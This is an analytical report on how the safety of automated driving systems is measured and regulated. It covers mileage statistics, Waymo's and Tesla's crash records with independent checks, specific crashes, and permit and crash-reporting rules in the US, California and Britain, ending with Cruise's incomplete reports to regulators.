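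Car owners can't learn from experience alone how much to trust an automated driving system. At Tesla's reported rate of one serious collision per 6 million miles, someone who drove 13,000 miles a year would have one about every 460 years on average. Rover planners can more easily judge how much to trust a rover because they review every drive and see every stop. A car owner sees only one car, and serious failures are so rare that a dangerous system and a safe one may seem the same for years.

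### Warnings, steering and monitors

Telling people about a system's limits seems an obvious remedy, and the simulator results support it, but names and advertisements sometimes mislead people. In one AAA survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive without any supervision (Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*). Regular use does not always correct the mistake. In an IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of Cadillac, Nissan or Tesla systems, many treated their vehicles as self-driving despite warnings (IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*).

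How a system responds to its driver may matter more than the instructions in its manual. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares owners of the two kinds of system. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, told Teslarati that the differences were sizable and suggested that people may be less willing to intervene if doing so switches the system off. The researchers relied on owners' accounts of what they would do, which are weaker evidence than observed behavior.

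Of these measures, driver monitoring has the best evidence that it changes behaviour, since the Tesla volunteers responded to a reminder within about three seconds on average. It limits reliance directly, so it can work even on someone who trusts the system too much. But those volunteers became quicker at answering reminders without becoming more attentive, so a monitor has to measure attention, not just responses to reminders. The NTSB wants Ford's monitor to add up short distractions over a longer period and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. That would fix the weaknesses the two crashes exposed, though nobody has yet shown how many crashes it would prevent.

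## Measuring whether driverless cars crash less than people

A single car owner sees too few crashes to judge an automated driving system, but a company with thousands of cars can pool their records. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver or safety driver in the vehicle). That distance is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same cities. It is too short to settle whether they kill fewer people, because even human drivers average a very long distance per death.

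### How many miles a proof would take

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles.

Suppose a driverless fleet has exactly this death rate, and deaths occur independently of one another. Its chance of covering *n* hundred million miles without a death is

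exp(−1.09 × *n*)

After 100 million miles this comes to 34%, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a clean record about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the fleet at least matches human drivers, the chance of such a lucky run has to fall to 5%:

exp(−1.09 × *n*) = 0.05, which gives *n* = 3.00 ÷ 1.09 = 2.75

The fleet therefore needs 275 million miles without a death. In 2016 that seemed hopeless, since 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken more than twelve years to drive that far. According to Waymo (2026), its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they could cover the distance in about 16 months.

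Each death in a crash involving driverless cars increases the distance they must drive to show that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. They must drive far enough that human drivers would be unlikely to have so few deaths over the same distance.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence of matching 1.09 per 100 million |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
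| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Proving that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for showing a 20% improvement. Over that distance, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about 55 deaths on average, and the better fleet about 44. Chance alone could easily move the better fleet's total up or down by ten, so the difference is barely distinguishable from chance.

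Ladkin points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that aerospace researchers had published similar work almost 25 years before RAND. The calculation assumes that the death rate stays constant, although a company may change its software many times over such a distance.

### Two deaths in 271 million miles

The first fatal crash involving one of Waymo's driverless cars happened in San Francisco in January 2025. A speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car, according to NBC Bay Area's Shaban. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that another vehicle struck and killed him less than a second later, and that its driver fled.

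A third death occurred in August 2026, after the period covered by the 271.3 million miles. A car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) also counts three fatal collisions by late August, and nobody had found Waymo at fault in any of them.

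The human rate of 1.09 includes every death, whoever was at fault, so Waymo's rate has to include these deaths too, even though its cars did not cause them. Leaving them out would give Waymo no deaths in 271.3 million miles, almost exactly RAND's target.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is 0.74 per 100 million, which is below the human rate. But with so few deaths, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million, more than double the human rate. With two deaths, Waymo would have needed 578 million miles to pass RAND's test. With the third death, it needs 711 million, which will take about two more years at its present pace if nobody else dies.

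The comparison with human drivers has already reversed once. In January 2026, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided about 127 million miles by the same two deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, which looked worse than the average American driver's one per 80 million or so. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Raifman calling this kind of figure "the most accurate measure of safety that we have". By June the mileage had more than doubled with no further deaths, and the same calculation gave one per 136 million. Because the rate went from worse than human to much better in a few months just from added mileage, it is not yet strong evidence of how safe the cars are.

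Dividing deaths by miles is also slightly unfair to Waymo. When two human drivers collide and someone dies, the national figures count one death and both cars' miles. If one of the cars is a Waymo, the death is counted against Waymo's miles alone. It is fairer to count every vehicle in a fatal crash, for both Waymo and human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide the numbers for human drivers in four areas where Waymo operates. On roads other than freeways, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

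At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026 instead of two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also probably favors Waymo, because its cars drive mostly on slow roads, where fatal crashes are less common. Philip Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take around 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough.

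Simulation offers some evidence in the meantime. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake. But the sample included only crashes in which people had failed, so the results show which human errors the software would not repeat and don't cover fatal errors that only the software would make.

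### Counting crashes that happen more often

Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so researchers can use them to compare driverless cars with human drivers sooner. Waymo publishes its rates of these crashes per million miles and compares them with human rates from police records. It has to solve several problems to make the two sets of rates comparable.

The first step is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, for the same reason as with deaths. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company that compared its own cars' crash rate with the lower figure would make them look far worse than they are.

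Crash rates also depend on where people drive. Waymo takes human crashes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six downtown. If 90% of their driving is in the suburbs, the city's average is 2.4. A robotaxi that does three quarters of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 6) = 5.

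Drivers also fail to report many crashes to police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises that rate by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

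The latest results run through June 2026. The counts in this table are inferred from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges in the last column account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, but not for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
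| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% in Waymo's figures through December 2025 to 94% in March 2026 and 95% in June. But the number of serious crashes seems to have stayed at three throughout, while the cars drove another 100 million miles. At their earlier rate, we would expect about two more serious crashes over that distance, so having none could plausibly be luck.

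Late police reports may also have made the reduction look larger than it is. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that classifies it that way, and it marks the severity as unknown until the report arrives. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%, which is still large.

Smaller samples need more caution. Through the end of March, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet that crashed at the human rate would still have had about a 30% chance of no serious crashes over that distance.

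### Outside checks on the company's figures

Waymo collects the mileage, writes the crash reports and employs the researchers, so outsiders have reason to want an independent check. Peer review helps by examining the method. Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) reports its main findings, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. The 85% figure reflects roughly two serious crashes where about 12 were expected, a result that could occur by chance if the true reduction were only 40%. Data from later miles have greatly reduced this uncertainty.

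Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased analysis and that "we don't have the raw data". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download Waymo's crash data. It quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, whose team reviews the reports, as saying that nothing obvious is missing. The reply is convincing about crashes, which federal rules require companies to report, but weaker on mileage, which Waymo discloses voluntarily and outsiders cannot fully audit. Still, if its cars were no safer than human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to show an injury crash rate 82% lower than theirs.

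Teoh and colleagues at IIHS provide the best independent check on the crashes. They began with 1,692 federal reports from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing many duplicates and reports of trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, they had 736 crashes.

The three researchers then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They accepted a judgement when two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. Only 159 crashes, including doubtful ones, met this standard. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

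Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which gives the 68% reduction mentioned earlier (95% range 60% to 75%). The reduction for injury crashes is 81%, close to Waymo's own result. The researchers' judgements are subjective, and they worked from descriptions that the companies had written and partly redacted. However, police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers classed as reportable and only 16% of the others, so the classification seems sensible.

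The sample is too small for some of the finer comparisons. In Austin, Waymo's cars had a crash rate 3% higher than people's, but that figure comes from two crashes. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but it comes from three crashes, and its uncertainty range runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high. In Waymo's larger sample, nine crashes injured cyclists, while human drivers would have had about 65 such crashes.

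The two sets of results differ more in San Francisco. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer, and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Much of the gap comes from the crash rates they use for human drivers. Before correcting for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for the city is about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark is lower, at 1.27, because it includes Oakland and other surrounding areas with less crowded streets.

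Waymo's benchmark fits its routes better but depends on more modelling. The choice of benchmark considerably changes the size of Waymo's advantage, but its latest injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 47% below even the lower human figure.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Comparing robotaxis with that average is useful for a city deciding whether to admit them, since those people are already driving on its streets. A sober, careful person choosing between a Waymo and their own car needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, which can't be made directly because no one records how many miles those drivers travel.

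A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles of robotaxi driving with those for human-driven cars. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than cars in general, and 90% fewer than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tend to have better safety equipment than older ones. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. The study doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful drivers, since people who own newer cars are not necessarily careful.

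Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark. Miller (2026) disputes a report that New York's for-hire drivers have a better record than Waymo's cars. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage across the range of outcomes it studies.

The time of day may also affect the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because it has no hourly mileage for human drivers. Of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 41% of Waymo's happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers'. If the robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

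### Empty cars, slow streets and new software

Unlike a human-driven car, a robotaxi may have nobody inside to be injured in a crash. Of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 were empty. Six of the 31 crashes with empty cars caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car had passengers.

As a rough correction, if every car had been occupied and the share of crashes with possible injuries had been 15 in 33 throughout, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's advantage would then be 66% instead of 75%. Empty seats therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries but not most of it. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

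Published per-mile crash rates include miles driven without passengers, which make up about half of Waymo's mileage in California. If each passenger mile needs one empty mile, the rate of injury crashes per passenger mile is double the published rate, and is 64% lower than the rate for human drivers instead of 82% lower. This adjustment is reasonable for someone who would otherwise have driven their own car, but too harsh for a comparison with ordinary taxis, which also drive empty.

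Liu also objects that Waymo's cars have driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The human benchmarks exclude freeways but include fast main roads. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or below, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by district reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one district can contain both a quiet street and a six-lane road. None of these results applies to freeways, where the cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes.

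The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a flawed update could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups makes each result less certain, and that it tests every version before release.

The available figures show no sign that Waymo's cars are becoming less safe. They had about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over the roughly 100 million miles added to the company's data between December 2025 and June 2026, compared with 0.7 before. At the current mileage, an update that doubled the injury rate would add two or three injury crashes a week, and the company could notice within a month or so. An update that doubled only the most serious crashes would add about one every five months, so the company has to catch it in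 testing before release.

### Harm that the crash rate leaves out

The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and someone ran into it from another direction in 24 more. The article identifies only one case, a collision with a child in Santa Monica, in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly have been responsible.

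The cars do not seem to be rear-ended more often than human drivers, although so many rear-end collisions could mean that they brake unexpectedly. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were rear-ended more often per mile than Waymo's cars, though with only 13 such crashes the difference might be due to chance. In Waymo's larger sample, its cars had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers, the smallest reduction for any common crash type.

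When the cars did contribute to a crash, it was usually because they had stopped in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

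Waymo's method does not count that crash because nothing touched the Waymo. The rule is reasonable because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that were not hit. But if robotaxis cause harm by blocking a lane more often than human drivers do, the method will miss it.

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. The Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin did not raise the company's crash rate, and repeated violations would not have raised it until one caused a crash. The rate also excludes the Waymo that delayed an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026 (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026).

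Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident for years, asking each time whether a competent person would have done the same. This is a poor way to estimate total harm, because people remember the robotaxi that hit someone and never hear about the crashes that were avoided, but it works well for finding specific faults. An average of 82% fewer injury crashes would not justify leaving the school-bus fault in place when Waymo could fix it and keep the rest of the benefit.

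### The child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision between a Waymo and a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. The Waymo was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school. The girl got out of a car queued on the other side of the street and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

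Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact (AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*). The company estimates that a human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

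Waymo modelled the human driver in this estimate as sober and watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. The difference in impact speed depends on how soon the software and the modelled driver each brake. With hard braking, a car needs about 2 metres more road to slow from 17 mph to 6 than from 17 to 14, and at 17 mph it covers that distance in roughly a quarter of a second. Waymo is in effect claiming that its software began to brake about a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have, which is believable.

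But the comparison appears to start the human driver at the same 17 mph, so it leaves out how fast a person would have chosen to approach. The speed limit was 25 mph at the point of impact, though the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier.

At 15 mph instead of 17, the car would probably have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming she appeared at the same distance ahead and it braked equally hard. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225.

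A careful driver might well have gone that slowly. It was drop-off time, with other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for those surroundings. Many human drivers would have gone faster than 17 mph on that street, so the collision does not show that the Waymo drove worse than average. Waymo's model supports only the claim that the software reacted well to a danger it had not slowed down for in advance.

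### Tesla's much shorter record

Tesla reports no injuries in 3.11 million miles of driverless robotaxi service. The calculation behind RAND's figure of 275 million miles gives a 95% upper bound of 3.00 ÷ 3.11, or about 0.96 injury crashes per million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly one per million.

Even the upper bound is lower than the human rate in Austin, where Tesla began its service. Teoh and colleagues estimate the human rate there at 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's adjusted estimate is 3.25. If Tesla's cars drove on similar streets and its reports are complete, the record is some evidence that its driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

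Tesla's record of 3.11 million miles without an injury crash does not show that its cars are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would have about a one in eight chance of the same record. Nor is the record useful evidence about serious injuries. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, we would expect fewer than one serious crash over that distance, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would be slightly more likely than not to have none.

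Tesla's figure leaves out the miles its robotaxis drove with an employee on board. The company reported two injury crashes in July 2025, when employees still rode in the cars. Leaving out supervised miles is reasonable because an employee may prevent crashes that the software would have caused, and Waymo leaves them out too. But outsiders need to know how many miles were supervised and how many were not. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* tried to calculate a crash rate for Tesla's service and ran into this problem, since Tesla had put safety drivers back in some of its cars and had not said how far those cars travelled.

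Understanding AI adds that Tesla redacts almost all the important details from its crash reports. Critics can read what happened in each of Waymo's crashes and argue about who was to blame, as they did over the one in Santa Monica, but they mostly have to trust Tesla's total.

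## Permits, crash reports and recalls

Outsiders know little about Tesla's robotaxi record because the company chooses how much of it to publish. But governments can require evidence before a driverless car carries passengers and a report when it crashes, and they can restrict or withdraw permission if the evidence is unfavorable. Before a car goes into service, though, the US federal government mostly relies on the manufacturer's assurances.

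### Self-certification and the Cybercab

NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, and the agency investigates if it has doubts. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The next day, NHTSA (2026) announced an audit of Tesla's certification, covering about 1,000 cars. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026) describes all of them as deployed, but Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) reports that only a small number were in service at launch.

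Regulators wrote the federal standards for cars with human drivers, and some of the standards cover parts such as brake pedals and mirrors. NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla decided that those requirements do not apply to a driverless car. The agency is revising several of the standards, but the current versions stay in force until it finishes. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove the old barriers and may disagree only about how fast to do it.

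Gear Live (2026) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, certified in July 2022 that its car without a steering wheel met federal safety standards, and that NHTSA began investigating in March 2023. In 2025 Zoox received an exemption from some of the standards and agreed to stop claiming that the car met them. Tesla has not applied for an exemption.

The audit would not show how well the Cybercab drives, whatever the result. The car could fail for lacking a mirror that no one would need, or meet every equipment standard and still drive into roadworks. On driving performance, NHTSA has only encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety assessments. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that these tend to be high-level descriptions and that NHTSA does not approve or comment on them.

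Koopman (2026), in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, proposes adding driving tests to the federal standards, covering school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He concedes that a test can't prove a car safe, but says the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road. They would also give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car passed and later broke those rules.

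### Permission in stages in California

California requires separate permits to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and finally to run a commercial service. Rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) set a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, which the state had previously excluded.

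The 50,000-mile requirement for the driverless stage is low. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about two hours. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for its cities, human drivers would average about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance. A fleet with five times that crash rate would still have roughly a 39% chance of finishing the stage without an injury crash. The requirement can reveal a car that has constant problems, but other evidence is needed to justify letting a car carry passengers.

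The DMV therefore also requires a written safety argument covering at least 14 areas, and may bring in outside experts to assess it. To grant a deployment permit, the DMV has to find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Covington points out that the rules don't define the term. The owner of an AUV could put a number on acceptable loss because the loss was his own. The DMV has to judge what is acceptable for everyone on the road, and it has not given a number.

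The new rules also give the DMV more ways to respond after it has issued a permit. It can limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Its November order keeping Waymo off freeways was one such restriction. A regulator whose only option is to suspend the whole permit may wait too long to act, because suspension also stops the driving that is going well.

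Since 1 July 2026, police in California have also been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026) that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. In his view, the importance of the notices depends on what happens as a result. They at least give the DMV a record of dangerous driving that did not end in a crash.

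### Britain's higher standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding test. Simon Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is stricter than matching the average driver, but there is no mileage record for careful drivers against which to compare the cars. The draft principles address this partly by describing how a car should behave, for example when anticipating hazards and responding to other road users.

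The government consulted on the draft until September 2026 and plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the whole Act to come into force from late 2027. It will then cover authorising vehicles, regulating them in use and investigating incidents.

One part started early so that companies could run pilot services. Since 15 May 2026, they have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers without a driver. Central government grants the permit, but in London the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), must also consent.

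Nobody had used this route in London by September. Uber and the British company Wayve began paid rides there on 3 September under an ordinary private hire licence. That licence requires a licensed driver in the seat, who remains legally responsible (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The companies had authorisation for 15 supervised cars, according to *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* (The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo told the same reporters it hoped to carry passengers without a driver by the end of the year.

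TfL had not yet published its guidance on consent when the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) appeared in October. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's road network. That doubt is reasonable, but London can only resolve it by letting some autonomous cars drive there. Starting with supervised cars is sensible, provided someone records how often the drivers intervene and why.

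| | US federal government | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before a service starts | The manufacturer | DMV, with separate approval for passenger services | Central government, with local consent |
| Main evidence | Compliance with equipment standards | Test miles and a safety case | Behaviour against safety principles, still in draft |
| Standard | Federal vehicle standards | No "unreasonable risk" | A careful and competent human driver |
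| Later powers | Investigations and recalls | Notices, restrictions, suspension | Investigations and sanctions once the full Act is in force |

### Making a safety case

California requires a written safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

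To support a claim that its car will not illegally pass a stopped school bus, a company has to show that the sensors recognise the bus and its signals, including in glare and rain, and that the car then stays stopped until the signals end. It also has to show that no other goal in the software can override the stop, that a remote worker cannot release the car by mistake, and that each software update preserves these protections. Each of these points needs its own evidence. Recordings of real buses might support the first, but they would not show what happens when a remote worker gives a wrong answer.

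UL 4600 is a standard for writing such arguments about vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman led its development, and the first edition appeared in 2020. It contains requirements and lists of hazards and past lessons for engineers to consider, but does not set a test for the car to pass. Koopman said this approach would help ensure safety without "overly constraining" a fast-changing technology (Underwriters Laboratories).

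A safety case is most useful for exposing gaps, because a reviewer can check what supports each claim. But a reviewer may not notice that a claim is missing if nobody thought to make it. The risk model for Autosub3 covered known faults carefully but left out collisions with the ice. UL 4600 describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and calls for design teams to add to its lists (UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*).

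Some companies objected that California's requirement goes further than UL 4600, but the DMV kept it. The extra work seems justified because the test mileage proves so little, although the benefit depends on whether the DMV's reviewers can challenge a company's engineers.

### What goes into a crash report

Once cars are on the road, the main federal source of evidence is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

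Suppose a robotaxi clips a cyclist on 3 March and the company learns of it that day. The company has to file a report by 8 March, even if the cyclist is unhurt, because the crash involved what the order calls a vulnerable road user. The same five-day limit applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag deploys or, for automated driving systems, if a vehicle needs towing. If the company learns later in March that the cyclist was injured, it has until 15 April to update the report.

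Companies have more time to report minor crashes, and must report them only for automated driving systems. If the robotaxi scrapes a parked car and does $400 of damage, the report is due by 15 April. If another driver does $400 of damage to the robotaxi, the company doesn't have to report it, because the threshold is $1,000 when the robotaxi is the one hit.

The order also covers crashes in which the robotaxi touched nothing but may have contributed, for example by stopping in a bad place. This includes the collision near the Golden Gate Bridge that Waymo leaves out of its crash rate.

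The company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would most want these items, because without them a reader can learn that a car hit a cyclist at a certain speed but not whether the car was driving where its maker intended. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

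A company also has to report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB investigators contacted it after a month. A manufacturer that collects less data from its cars will therefore seem to have fewer crashes. Even companies with plenty of data may report crashes late. By October 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports came several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)).

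NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes and another reports six. If the first company's cars drove 60 million miles and the second's drove 1 million, the second has six times the crash rate. The agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this problem, but the agency could solve it by requiring companies to report mileage, as California now does. NHTSA has already required one company to do so.

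### Cruise and the missing sentence

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a crash, but here the software needed to identify what the car had hit to determine whether moving was safe.

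Cruise then gave NHTSA several accounts of the crash. The dates come from NHTSA's *Consent Order*, and the details of the call come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

| Date in 2023 | What Cruise provided | Dragging included? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | Spoken summary on a video call | No |
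| 3 October, same call | Video of the crash | Yes, but that part did not play |
| 3 October, later | Copy of the video | Yes |
| 3 October, afternoon | First written report | No |
| 11 October | Second written report | No |
| 3 November | Updated written report | Yes |

NHTSA had the video within a day, but for a month the official description left out the most serious thing the car had done. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had intended to let the "video speak for itself" in meetings with officials, and that connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of those meetings (Cruise). The firm blamed Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators, according to Fortune (2024).

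California's DMV said it had seen only part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October (Luu). Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Newsday).

Cruise's financial penalties were small, totaling about $2.1 million. California's utilities commission settled for $112,500 in June 2024. In September NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days. In November Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record, paid a $500,000 fine and agreed to three years of conditions in return for a deferred prosecution. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition, and moved the work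 into driver assistance.

Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, and the suspension was the better response to what the DMV knew. A regulator can tolerate a rare failure if it trusts the company to describe it accurately. That trust matters because most of the evidence about a driverless fleet comes from the company. Once Cruise had left the dragging out of two reports, its other reports were weaker evidence too. When Cruise reviewed them, it found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

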